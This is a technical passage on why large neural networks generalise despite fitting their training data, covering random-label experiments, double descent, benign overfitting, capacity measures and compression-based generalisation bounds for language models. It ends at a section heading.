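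All four networks fitted more than 99% of the random labels, and Inception and the larger fully connected network fitted every one. Their test accuracy was about 10%, chance level. Training used the same settings as for the true labels and took only a small constant factor longer. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

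Memorising labels takes up little of such a network's capacity. A random choice among ten labels carries 3.3 bits, so 50,000 of them carry about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per parameter of the small Inception network. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different examples with d input values each. In their network, d weights combine each input into a single score, chosen so that no two examples have the same score. Each of the n hidden units outputs zero until the score passes its threshold, then rises linearly. With one threshold just below each example's score, the lowest-scoring example switches on one unit, the next switches on two, and so on. The output weights can then be set one at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring example, because each added unit outputs zero for all the examples already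 fitted.

They also trained on the true labels with the usual regularisers on and off. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Cropping means training on randomly shifted crops of the images, a form of data augmentation. In every run, the network fitted at least 99.8% of its training images.

| Network | Cropping and weight decay | Cropping only | Weight decay only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
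| Inception | 89.1 | 89.3 | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| AlexNet | 81.2 | 79.7 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | – | – | 53.4 | 52.4 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | – | – | 50.4 | 50.5 |

Cropping added three to four points and weight decay at most 1.6. On ImageNet, regularisers made much more difference.

| Regularisers on ImageNet | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points |
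|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, dropout and weight decay | 92.2 | 77.8 | 14.3 |
| Augmentation only | 92.3 | 73.0 | 19.4 |
| Weight decay only | 90.6 | 67.2 | 23.4 |
| None | 99.5 | 59.8 | 39.7 |

### What the experiment refutes

Without regularisers, the small Inception network had a gap of 14 points on true labels and 90 points on random labels. The network, its size and the training settings were the same in both runs, so none of them can explain on its own why the gap was smaller on true labels. The VC dimension and other capacity measures that depend only on the network's design cannot explain it either. Uniform stability, which measures how far a training procedure's result can change when one example is replaced, has the same limitation because it does not depend on the labels.

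The success of very large models that fit their training data exactly does not contradict the classical theorems, because a model that lacks their guarantee may still do well on a particular source of data. It also does not contradict bounds that depend on the trained model, such as those based on compression, because a network trained on random labels may be much harder to compress than one trained on correct labels.

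Regularisation is still useful. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisers are neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap. "Not necessary" is fair for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet, removing all the regularisers lowered test accuracy by 18 points and nearly tripled the gap. Architecture mattered even more. Inception and the three-layer fully connected network are about the same size, and both fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly. Without regularisers, Inception reached 86% on the test set and the fully connected network reached 52%. Weight sharing therefore helped a network that could memorise the whole dataset anyway, which the classical argument for limiting capacity doesn't explain.

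The CIFAR-10 results also provide little evidence about the harm of fitting noise, since nearly all the labels in that dataset are correct. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, the networks still reached zero training error. The networks learned the pattern that remained, but their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to the 90% expected from random guessing.

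### Double descent

In 2019 Belkin, Daniel Hsu, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal proposed a single curve to describe both textbook overfitting and the behaviour of very large models. As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as the textbooks predict. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. They named this pattern double descent. In one of their examples, a network with a single hidden layer was trained to classify 4,000 handwritten digits. Its test error peaked near 40,000 parameters, about one for each output it had to fit, since each image had ten outputs.

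Later that year Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the pattern in modern image networks and in transformers, the design behind current language models. They defined a training procedure's capacity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error, and expected trouble wherever that number is close to the size of the training set. (Other researchers argue that double descent depends on how one counts parameters.) Their definition implies that test error can peak in three ways:

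- **Model size.** Widening a network takes it through the threshold. The peak is higher when more of the training labels are wrong.
- **Data size.** More examples need a larger model to fit them, so the peak moves towards larger models. A translation model of intermediate size could do worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.
- **Training time.** A network fits more examples the longer it trains, so the test error of a large one can fall, rise and fall again in a single run.

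In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) changed 30% of the CIFAR-10 training labels to wrong ones and trained fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers. For about 100 epochs, the seven-layer network learned only the correctly labelled images. Then it began to fit the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000. The test loss then fell until epoch 100,000, even though the network was by then fitting the wrong labels well.

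The two smaller networks fitted the data just as closely after a million epochs, but their test loss never fell a second time, so an exact fit is not enough to produce the second descent. Kubo and colleagues suggest that the large network separates its responses to correctly and wrongly labelled images in its later layers. The five-layer network separated them about equally well, however, so that cannot be the whole explanation. Even after the test loss has come down from its peak, it may still be well above what the same network would reach with correct labels.

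### Which exact fit gradient descent finds

Least squares is the simplest model that shows double descent, and its mathematics is fully worked out. When the number of features p is larger than the number of examples n, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, and the training procedure determines which set is used.

Suppose there is one training input, (3, 4), with label 25. Any weights with 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 25 fit it, including (3, 4) and (7, 1). Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the input to the weights, so a run that starts from zero moves along the direction (3, 4) and stops at the weights (3, 4). The squares of these weights add up to 25, while those of (7, 1) add up to 50. A run that starts from (4, −3) ends at (7, 1) instead, because (4, −3) is at right angles to the input and the updates never change that part of the weights.

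The same argument holds with more examples. Weights that start at zero remain a linear combination of the training inputs, and adding a component at right angles to all of those inputs would make the weight vector longer without changing any training prediction. Gradient descent from zero therefore finds the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Ridge regression approaches the same solution as λ shrinks to zero, so training an unpenalised model this way, with more features than examples, still favours small weights as ridge does.

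That preference can work well in practice. Zhang and colleagues computed minimum-norm fits for kernel methods, which behave like linear models with a huge number of features. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the test error was 1.2%, or 0.6% when they first applied a wavelet transform to the images. Adding a ridge penalty improved neither result. On CIFAR-10, after preprocessing with random convolutional filters, the exact fit had a test error of 17%, and adding a penalty reduced it to 15%.

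Small weights do not guarantee good predictions, though. In the MNIST experiment, the wavelet transform raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 while halving the error.

### Why the error peaks and then falls

The single training example can also have noise e in its label. If the model has one feature with value x, an exact fit then adds e/x to the weight. This is very large when x is close to zero, and if x follows a standard normal distribution, the expected square of e/x is infinite. If the model instead has 100 independent features of this kind, the minimum-norm fit spreads the noise over all of them, and the sum of their squared values, about 100, is almost never close to zero. The expected squared length of the noise in the weights is then s/98, where s is the noise variance.

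Fitting the training data exactly causes trouble when the number of features, p, is close to the number of examples, n. The training inputs then vary little in some direction, but the model must use that direction to fit every noisy label exactly, so it needs a very large weight there. With far more features than examples, the model can use other directions to fit the labels.

Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, derive the error on both sides of the threshold for large problems in which all features are independent and equally spread. Write a for p/n and M for the mean square of the signal. If training starts from zero weights,

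true error = s/(1 − a) when a is below 1,

true error = M(1 − 1/a) + s × a/(a − 1) when a is above 1.

In the second formula, the first term is the signal the model misses. The n training inputs cover only n of the p directions, and the minimum-norm fit has zero weight in all the others. The second term is the noise in the new label plus the error from fitting noise in the training labels.

The table sets M and s to 1. Its last column shows the test error of ridge regression with the best λ, which random matrix theory gives as 1 + (√(1 + 4a²) − 1)/(2a).

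| Features per example (a) | Training error, no penalty | True error, no penalty | True error, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 11.09 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.01 | 1.95 |

Read from top to bottom, the table shows a model trained on 100 examples growing from 10 features to 1,000. Read from bottom to top, it shows a model with 100 features being trained on more data. Increasing the data from 50 examples to 91 raises that model's error from 2.50 to 11.09.

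A well-chosen penalty removes the peak, as it did in Hastie's simulation with 100 examples, so someone who tunes λ at each size may never see it. Starting from nonzero weights makes the unpenalised fit worse. If the initial weights have the same mean square as the true ones, the error at a = 2 rises from 2.50 to 3.00, because the weights keep their starting values in directions the training data don't cover.

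The second descent also achieves very little in this example, because the model's error never falls below 2, the error of always predicting zero, however many features it has. This happens because the signal has a fixed total strength spread evenly across the features, so each feature carries less of it as more are added. A very large model can beat a small one only if the extra features add information or the preference for small weights suits the problem.

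Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give an example in which the preference does match, fitting curves with Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial of each degree. In the usual scaling, the degree-10 polynomial needs a squared weight 21 times that of the constant term to have the same average size. The minimum-norm fit therefore uses low degrees as far as possible, much like Wilson's penalised polynomials, and uses high degrees mainly to reach the individual noisy points.

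Lavie and colleagues measured the total test error over three target functions. They had to choose the number of terms carefully when it was smaller than the number of examples, but any number much larger than that worked well. With that many terms, the strength of the preference for low degrees mattered, but a wide range of strengths gave good results. They conclude that a very large model is the safer choice when developers can afford to train only once, as with large language models. This advice assumes plenty of varied data, because language models trained repeatedly on the same text can get worse as they grow.

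### When fitting the noise is harmless

In 2020, Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler worked out when a minimum-norm fit to noisy data comes close to the best possible error, which they called benign overfitting. The training inputs must vary a lot in a few directions, far fewer than there are examples, and only slightly in many others, far more than there are examples. The model can then fit the noise using the directions with little variation, which barely affects its predictions on new inputs.

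To see how, suppose there are 100 examples and ten useful features, each with variance 1, plus 10,000 irrelevant features, each with variance 0.001. An example's 10,000 irrelevant values act as a fingerprint. Any two fingerprints are almost at right angles, and each has a squared length of about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. To change its prediction on one training example by an amount r, the model can add a multiple of that example's fingerprint to its weights, which costs r²/10 in squared weights and hardly affects the other examples. The minimum-norm fit therefore minimises

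sum of squared useful weights + (sum of squared residuals)/10,

where the residuals are whatever the useful features leave unexplained. Multiplying by 10 turns this into the ridge objective with λ = 10. The exact fit is a ridge regression on the ten useful features, with every residual stored on a fingerprint.

Each useful weight keeps about 100/110, or 91%, of its least-squares value. A new input's fingerprint is almost at right angles to the stored ones, so it picks up only about 100/10,000, or 1%, of the residual variance. With noise variance 1 and a signal of the same size, the training error is zero but the true error is about 1.1, roughly the same as for least squares on the ten useful features alone.

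The result depends on the number and variance of the irrelevant features. With only 200 of them, the fingerprints would overlap heavily and new predictions would pick up much of the stored noise. If their variance were 1, λ would be 10,000 and the useful weights would shrink almost to nothing. The signal also has to lie in the wide directions, as ridge regression assumes.

Many explanations of why large networks generalise appeal to the simplicity of the solution that training selects, such as its small norm. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole set of models, and that no comparable theorem connects the simplicity of a single model to a small gap. Bartlett's theorem does connect the minimum norm to a low error, but only for data of a particular shape. The explanation therefore depends on that assumption about the data, and nobody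 has shown that photographs or text satisfy it for the features a trained network uses.

Most exact fits to noisy data are neither harmless nor disastrous. Neil Mallinar and colleagues (2022) sorted them by what happens as the training set grows:

- **Benign:** the true error approaches the best possible value.
- **Tempered:** it settles at a worse value. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is wrong about 10% of the time, however much data it has.
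- **Catastrophic:** the fit becomes useless. Lavie and colleagues give the peak of double descent as the typical case.

Zhang's partly random labels look more tempered than benign, since every added portion of noise raised the test error.

### Learning a rule and its exceptions

Some isolated facts are worth memorising, unlike the noise discussed so far, which a model can at best memorise without harm. English verbs mostly form the past tense with "-ed", but a language model also has to memorise that "go" becomes "went". In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Physical Review X, November 2026), Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová work out exactly when a model can both learn rules and memorise facts.

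In their model, a linear rule sets most of the training labels, and a fraction ε of them are random. The learner isn't told which labels are random, so during training they are no different from ordinary label noise. But it is scored both on applying the rule to new inputs and on returning the stored label for each random example. A linear classifier can't do both well, however strong the regularisation penalty. The main results concern kernel methods, which here are equivalent to infinitely wide networks with a random, fixed first layer and a trained last layer.

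For these, the whole design of the network enters through two numbers. One measures how strongly its features respond to the input in a straight line, which helps with the rule. The other measures everything else in the features, which provides room for memorising, like the fingerprints above. For squared error, the best ridge penalty for learning the rule is

(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1) × linear strength − memory strength,

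or zero if this is negative. With 10% random labels, the factor in brackets is 0.94. The memory part acts as a built-in penalty, and the explicit penalty only has to supply what is missing. If the memory strength is exactly 0.94 times the linear strength, the best penalty is zero, and one model learns the rule as well as any kernel method with squared error can while recalling every exception.

With a weaker memory part, the model needs an explicit penalty to learn the rule as well as it can, and it then forgets some of the exceptions. ReLU units, the most common kind, are in this group, with a ratio of 0.36. With a stronger memory part, the model recalls every exception, but the built-in penalty is too strong and it learns the rule less well.

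A model can therefore recall its training data exactly without making more errors on new inputs, but only if its design suits the share of exceptions in the data. Even then, kernel methods improve slowly with more data. With 2.2 examples per input dimension, the best kernel with squared error gets the rule wrong on 20.8% of new inputs, close to the 20.1% of the best possible method. But the kernel's error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, while the best possible error falls in inverse proportion to the number itself. Halving the kernel's error therefore takes four times as much data instead of twice as much, and no choice of kernel or penalty changes this for squared error.

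Networks that learn their own features may be better at combining memorisation with generalisation. Farné and colleagues trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on 6,144 images, of which 1,228 were cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. They then froze everything except the last layer and refitted it with penalties of different strengths. When the features were random, the last layer that did best on new cats and dogs got the labels of a substantial share of the training cars wrong. When the features came from a trained four-layer network, the best last layer reproduced every car's label. The result for a trained two-layer network was in between.

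The theory doesn't cover trained features, and the experiment tests them on a fairly easy case. All the exceptions are cars, so a network that can recognise a car can handle them separately from the rule. Mislabelled cats would be harder to separate. Saravanan's *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers* extends the theory towards language models by analysing a small transformer with trained features. Part of the transformer's internal representation carries the optimal rule, and an independent part is left over.

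Memorising can also improve predictions on new inputs. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2026), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, prove for a linear setting that a model which has memorised examples of rare features can predict correctly when those features appear in a new combination. A penalty strong enough to prevent the model from memorising rare examples would remove that ability along with the noise.

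## Which measure of capacity predicts the gap

In Zhang's experiment, the same network had a far larger gap when trained on random labels than on true ones, so its parameter count cannot predict the difference between the two gaps. Some theorists conclude that the classical theory does not apply to large networks. Others reply that it does, and that the only mistake is measuring capacity by counting parameters.

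Any replacement for the count must at least be able to take different values in those two runs.

| Measure | Computed from | Can it differ between true and random labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | The network's design | No |
| VC dimension | The network's design | No |
| Size of the weights | The trained weights | Yes |
| Effective number of parameters | How strongly predictions respond to the training labels | For trees, yes; for least squares, no |
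| Compressed size | The trained model and a file format | Yes, if the format allows files of different lengths |
| Bits memorised | The trained model and its training data | Yes |

### Recounting the parameters in double descent

Belkin's group found double descent in neural networks, decision trees, boosting and linear regression. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) repeated the last three experiments in *A U-turn on Double Descent* and noticed that each one added parameters in one way before the peak in test error and in another way after it.

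The tree experiment used 10,000 images of handwritten digits. A single tree gained leaves until it fitted its training data and could grow no further. To add more parameters, Belkin's group then averaged more and more full-sized trees. The horizontal axis of their plot shows the total number of leaves, but to the right of the peak that total rises because the number of trees increases. When Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately, the second descent disappeared. The error followed an ordinary U or L shape as they added leaves to a fixed number of trees, while adding trees with a fixed number of leaves lowered the error and never raised it. They could move or remove the peak by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees. The boosting experiment has the same structure, with boosting rounds in place of leaves.

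Linear regression is less obvious, because only the number of features grows. But n examples can determine at most n directions. Curth and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm fit with more than n features is the same as ordinary least squares on n combined features, which summarise how the training inputs vary. Extra raw features improve those n combinations without giving the fit any more freedom. The researchers could produce curves with several peaks, at positions unrelated to the number of examples, by alternating between the two ways of adding parameters.

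They also wanted one number that would work for all three methods. In each method, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so label noise of variance s gives the prediction a variance of s times the sum of the squared weights. They therefore define

effective parameters = n × average, over a set of inputs, of the sum of squared weights.

At the training inputs, this measure equals p for least squares and n/k for an average of the k nearest labels. Unlike the covariance definition given earlier, it can also be computed at new inputs, which have no training label.

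The least-squares formulas in the previous section show what this changes. The table takes 100 examples, with signal and noise of equal size.

| Features | Effective parameters, training inputs | Effective parameters, new inputs | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 90 | 90 | 900 | 10.00 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,000 | 11.09 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 2.01 |

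At new inputs, the effective number of parameters rises up to the peak and then falls, so by this measure the model with 1,000 features is about as small as the one with ten. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error in Belkin's experiments against this number, the curves with a second descent became U-shaped.

The effective number describes variance but leaves out bias. In the table, ten features and 1,000 features give the same effective number but very different errors, because the larger model misses 90% of the signal. For least squares, the effective number depends only on the inputs, so it is the same for true and random labels. The gap is larger on random labels because the noise variance is larger, and nobody knows that variance in advance.

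Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks, where double descent matters most. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the measure to them by approximating each training step as a linear update, so that a network's predictions are approximately weighted sums of its training labels. Under this measure, double descent is compatible with the textbook trade-off, at least for trees, boosting and regression.

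### A bound that depends on the chosen model

The effective number of parameters describes a fit but provides no guarantee about it. A small change to the bound for a finite set of models gives a guarantee for one particular model. The original bound divides the allowed failure probability d equally among the M models, which produces the ln M term. An unequal division instead gives each model h a share P(h), fixed before the data are seen, and allows it a failure probability of d × P(h). The shares must add up to at most 1.

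For one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true error exceeds the training error by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to d × P(h) and solving for t gives

t = √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/d)) / 2n].

By the union bound, the chance that any model exceeds its own tolerance is at most the sum of d × P(h), which is at most d. So with probability at least 1 − d, every model satisfies

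true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/d)) / 2n].

If M models have equal shares, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln M, which gives the earlier bound. Unequal shares allow the set to be infinite, as long as its members can be listed one by one. The bound holds however training picks the model, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) emphasises. The shares, called a prior, must not depend on the training data, but they don't have to reflect anyone's beliefs, and training doesn't have to use them. The bound is still true if the prior is badly chosen, but it is loose.

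File size supplies a convenient prior. Any model on a computer is a string of bits. If no file is the beginning of another, the numbers 2 to the power −C, where C is a file's length in bits, add up to at most 1, so they can serve as shares. Ordinary files don't meet that condition, but a small correction repairs this, and Wilson gives

ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

We can then train a model by any method, measure its training error and file size, and put both into the bound. The bound would be tightest if we used the length of the shortest program that produces the model, which is the model's Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody can compute that length in general, but every actual file is at least as long.

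Earlier, a thousand 32-bit parameters and 10,000 examples gave a useless bound of 1.05. If the trained model can be compressed from 32,000 bits to 1,000, the bound falls to 0.19. It falls because the trained model takes fewer bits to store, even though the set of possible models is unchanged.

Most lists of n random yes/no labels cannot be written in much less than n bits, so a model that reproduces such a list from the inputs needs a file of at least about n bits. The bound on its true error is then at least √(ln 2 / 2), or 59%, however large n is. A coin toss has an error of 50%, so no choice of file format can produce a false guarantee for such a model.

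PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a model drawn at random from a distribution Q. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P, which measures how far Q has moved from the prior. If 1,024 models have equal prior probability and fit the data equally well, drawing one of them at random reduces this term by ln 1,024, or ten bits, because the file no longer needs to include the choice of model.

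### How tight the bounds are for language models

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first bounds on language models' loss that are lower than the loss from guessing. They measured loss in bits per token, and guessing uniformly among the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of 15.62 bits. Loss measured this way has no upper limit, because a model can assign a token a probability near zero. They therefore mixed a little uniform guessing into every prediction, which gives the loss a finite range. The square-root term in the bound is multiplied by that range.

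They treated each document as one example. This left few examples for a model of 124 million parameters, so they had to compress it heavily. They started from random weights and trained only a small set of numbers, which determined a low-rank change to some of the weight matrices.

| GPT-2 small, bits per token | Bound | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed during training | 12.12 | 10.53 |
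| Trained normally | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The bound was useful for a model that often wrote ungrammatical text, but useless for the model that wrote well, which is the one people would want to understand.

A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents. Tokens in a document are not independent, so the team replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a version for sequences in which each step may depend on the earlier ones. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they needed no special training and only had to round the weights of existing models to about two bits each.

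| Model | Bound, bits per token |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 7.61 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 10.47 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 4.51 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.39 |

Random guessing gives a loss of 14.97 bits per token for LLaMA2, so these bounds are far from vacuous. But within each family the bounds get worse as the models get larger, even though the larger LLaMA models fit the text better. With the same number of bits per parameter, ten times as many parameters make the square-root term about 3.2 times as large.

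The token bound also covers less than the document bound. It limits the expected loss on a fresh next token only after contexts already in the text. This is like testing a model on fresh labels at the same inputs, and a model that fits its data closely can have a quite different error at new inputs. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this expected loss still matters because many different tokens can follow most contexts. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, their estimate of it had a correlation of about 98% with accuracy on other tasks.

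Later bounds rank models of different sizes better. Developers usually increase data and parameters together, so the number of parameters per token stays roughly constant. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) shows that the bound can then improve with scale, because in larger models the loss varies less from token to token and rounding the weights does less damage. *Requential Coding* (2026) compresses models further using self-generated training data. Its bounds improve as models grow even when the data is held fixed, tracking the true test loss, and they are tighter than those from an idealised four-bit rounding that loses no accuracy.

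All these figures depend on both the model and how well someone can compress it, so a loose bound may mean only that nobody has yet found a way to compress the model further.

### Counting what a model has memorised

A model's file size limits how much it could have stored about its training examples. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the stored amount directly in *How much do language models memorize?* A model that assigns probability q to a sequence can compress it to log₂(1/q) bits, so a memorised sequence compresses to very few bits.

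They trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. A sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and as in the earlier experiment with adapters, a model can encode it in fewer bits only by memorising it. As the training set grew, the total number of bits stored rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences.

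Models with one to eight layers could memorise at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision stored nothing. Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this figure with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits with a similar method on another family of transformers. In each case, though, storage grew in proportion to the number of parameters. The parameter count is therefore a good guide to the most a model can memorise, but a poor guide to how much it memorises from a given dataset.

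Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text with duplicates removed. To separate memorised examples from general knowledge of the language, they counted only the bits a model saved in encoding the text, compared with a reference model trained on much more text. Small datasets were memorised almost completely. The loss on new text rose as the information in the data approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the data exceeded it, so double descent began where the data no longer fitted into the model. They suggest that a model which can't store examples one by one has to save space by sharing information between them, and that this shared information carries over to new text.

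One model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store roughly 29 billion bits, so memorising individual examples could lower its average training loss by at most about 0.002 bits per token. The generalisation gap should therefore be very small, at least on text that appears only once in the training data.

They also tested whether someone could tell from the loss alone if an example was in the training set, which is possible only if there is a gap. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, the test scored 0.96 with 19 million training examples and 0.55 with 171 million, where 0.5 means guessing.

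### Measures that change when the error does not

The size of the weights should be a good candidate measure for large networks, because gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested this and many other measures by changing one detail of training at a time, in ways that barely affected the test error.

Their main example is the path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing. With one common optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, the path norm was about 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as the data increased. With another optimiser, Adam, at the same learning rate, it was about 0.1 and moved up and down. When they reduced Adam's learning rate tenfold, the path norm started between 100,000 and a million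 and fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the data increased. The reduction also reversed how the path norm responded to wrong labels. After a network had fitted every training example, its path norm kept drifting, up or down depending on the optimiser.

One problem with using weight size to measure capacity is that it can change without changing the function a network computes. Many modern networks rescale their internal signals, so multiplying certain weights by a constant leaves every prediction the same. Zhang and Louis prove that two training schedules can produce identical predictions at every step while the weights under one of them grow enormously.

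PAC-Bayes measures based on how far the weights move in training were steadier. But one of the best regarded gave nearly the same values for networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, although their test errors differ widely.

The compression bounds for image networks also did poorly. Their complexity term hardly changed as the training set grew, and it was about the same for easy and hard datasets. Instead, the training error of the compressed network rose towards the test error. The compression method probably fixes the number of stored values in advance, so the file is about the same length whatever the network learns. The size of a copy of a language model stored at two bits per parameter likewise depends on the parameter count, and the bound is informative only because the model fits far more text than its file could hold.

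Parameter counts were the most stable measure, but they can't predict differences in the gap between networks of the same design, because those networks all have the same count. One bound did well on data of varying difficulty. It is a PAC-Bayes bound with Q equal to the prior restricted to networks that fit the whole training set, and it uses the probability that a network with random weights fits that set. Random weights are far more likely to produce structured labels than random labels. The bound was close to the actual error, ranked the three datasets correctly and rose smoothly as labels were corrupted. However, Zhang and Louis had to estimate it from an approximation to very wide networks, so the estimate ignores the optimiser and cannot reflect features that a network learns during training.

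### Does any theorem connect a simple model to a small gap?

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorem applies to sets of models, not single models, and would hold equally well for a small set of extremely complicated functions. Newer explanations call a single model simple because it has small weights, is smooth or has a short description, but they argue that these explanations use the familiar word without a theorem to support it. Which of two models has the shorter description can also depend on the language used to describe them.

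The prior-weighted bound looks like a counterexample because it relates one model's file size to its gap for any source of independent examples, without assuming that the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that such bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, so the explanation still depends on an assumption about the problem. That is true, but much the same applies to the classical theory, because whether a small set contains a model with low training error also depends on the problem. In both cases the user can check after training by measuring file size and training error, and the guarantee holds whatever their values.

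Their complaint about the word "simplicity" is harder to answer, because the proof never uses simplicity. Suppose someone chooses a file format in which one huge, irregular lookup table has a one-bit file. If they choose the format before seeing the data, and the table then fits 10,000 new examples, its gap is almost certainly small, because a table written in advance is very unlikely to match so many labels by luck. The bound depends on singling out the model before seeing the data, and a short file in a standard format is one way to do that. At most 2 to the power C models can have files of C bits or fewer, so the theorem can also be read as one about nested sets, with file length in place of VC dimension. This is Vapnik's structural risk minimisation, so the contrast between sets and single models is less sharp than either side suggests.

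The bound is weakest in the case that started the debate, an exact fit to noisy data. Suppose a simple rule determines yes/no labels and 10% of them are flipped at random. A model that fits all n labels has to store which ones were flipped, which takes at least about 0.47n bits. A model with true error e gets n examples right by luck with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the model's share, 2^(−0.47n), guarantees only that the true error is at most about 28%, whatever the size of n. When the memorised flips do no harm elsewhere, as in the fingerprint example, the true error can be close to 10%. File size grows with every memorised exception, including the harmless ones, so it can't distinguish a benign fit from a damaging one.

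Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, make their assumption about the data instead. Their bound on the gap depends on the Rényi entropy of the data source, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, and not on the model. Random labels spread the probability more widely, which explains their larger gap. But the number of examples needed to guarantee a small gap grows exponentially with the entropy, and Suzuki and Wang prove that this cannot be avoided in general. A source with N equally likely examples requires on the order of N training examples, enough to see most of the possible ones. Photographs almost never repeat, so this bound can hardly explain why image networks generalise.

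Wilson can therefore still say that long-standing theorems give real guarantees for very flexible models, and that a large set of possible functions is no obstacle when the chosen one can be compressed into a short file. Sterkenburg and colleagues can still say that small norms and smoothness have no comparable guarantee outside special cases, and that the compression bounds don't explain why networks trained on photographs and text are compressible.

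## Whether weight decay and dropout narrow the gap in large networks

Weight decay and dropout both lower the effective number of parameters of a linear model, which narrows its generalisation gap. Whether they also narrow the gap in a large network depends partly on how often the network trains on each example. An image network may pass through its training set hundreds of times. Most language-model pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes a single pass over a huge collection of web pages, as *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes.

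### Why a single pass leaves almost no gap

A network trains on small batches of examples. During the first pass through the data, each batch is new to the network, so the loss on that batch just before the update is an unbiased estimate of the true loss. The batch gradient is the gradient of the true loss plus noise that averages to zero, so training reduces the true loss directly. This no longer holds on a second pass, because the weights already reflect the quirks of each batch and the batch loss underestimates the true loss.

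The finished model still does slightly better on text it has trained on. The difference is small because a single update per example moves the weights very little towards fitting that example, and later updates partly undo the change. By the earlier estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model, memorising could lower the training loss by at most about 0.002 bits per token. Text that appears on many web pages is an exception, because the model has already trained on it when it reaches the later copies.

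D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, compared training with many passes over the data to training with one, using a dataset of 5 million small images. They gave every network the same amount of training but varied the number of distinct images from 10,000, which meant 500 passes, to 5 million, which meant one. With many passes, the networks reached zero training error with or without weight decay, and weight decay lowered the test error. With one pass, the generalisation gap vanished, but weight decay still made the networks slightly more accurate.

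### What weight decay does when there is no gap

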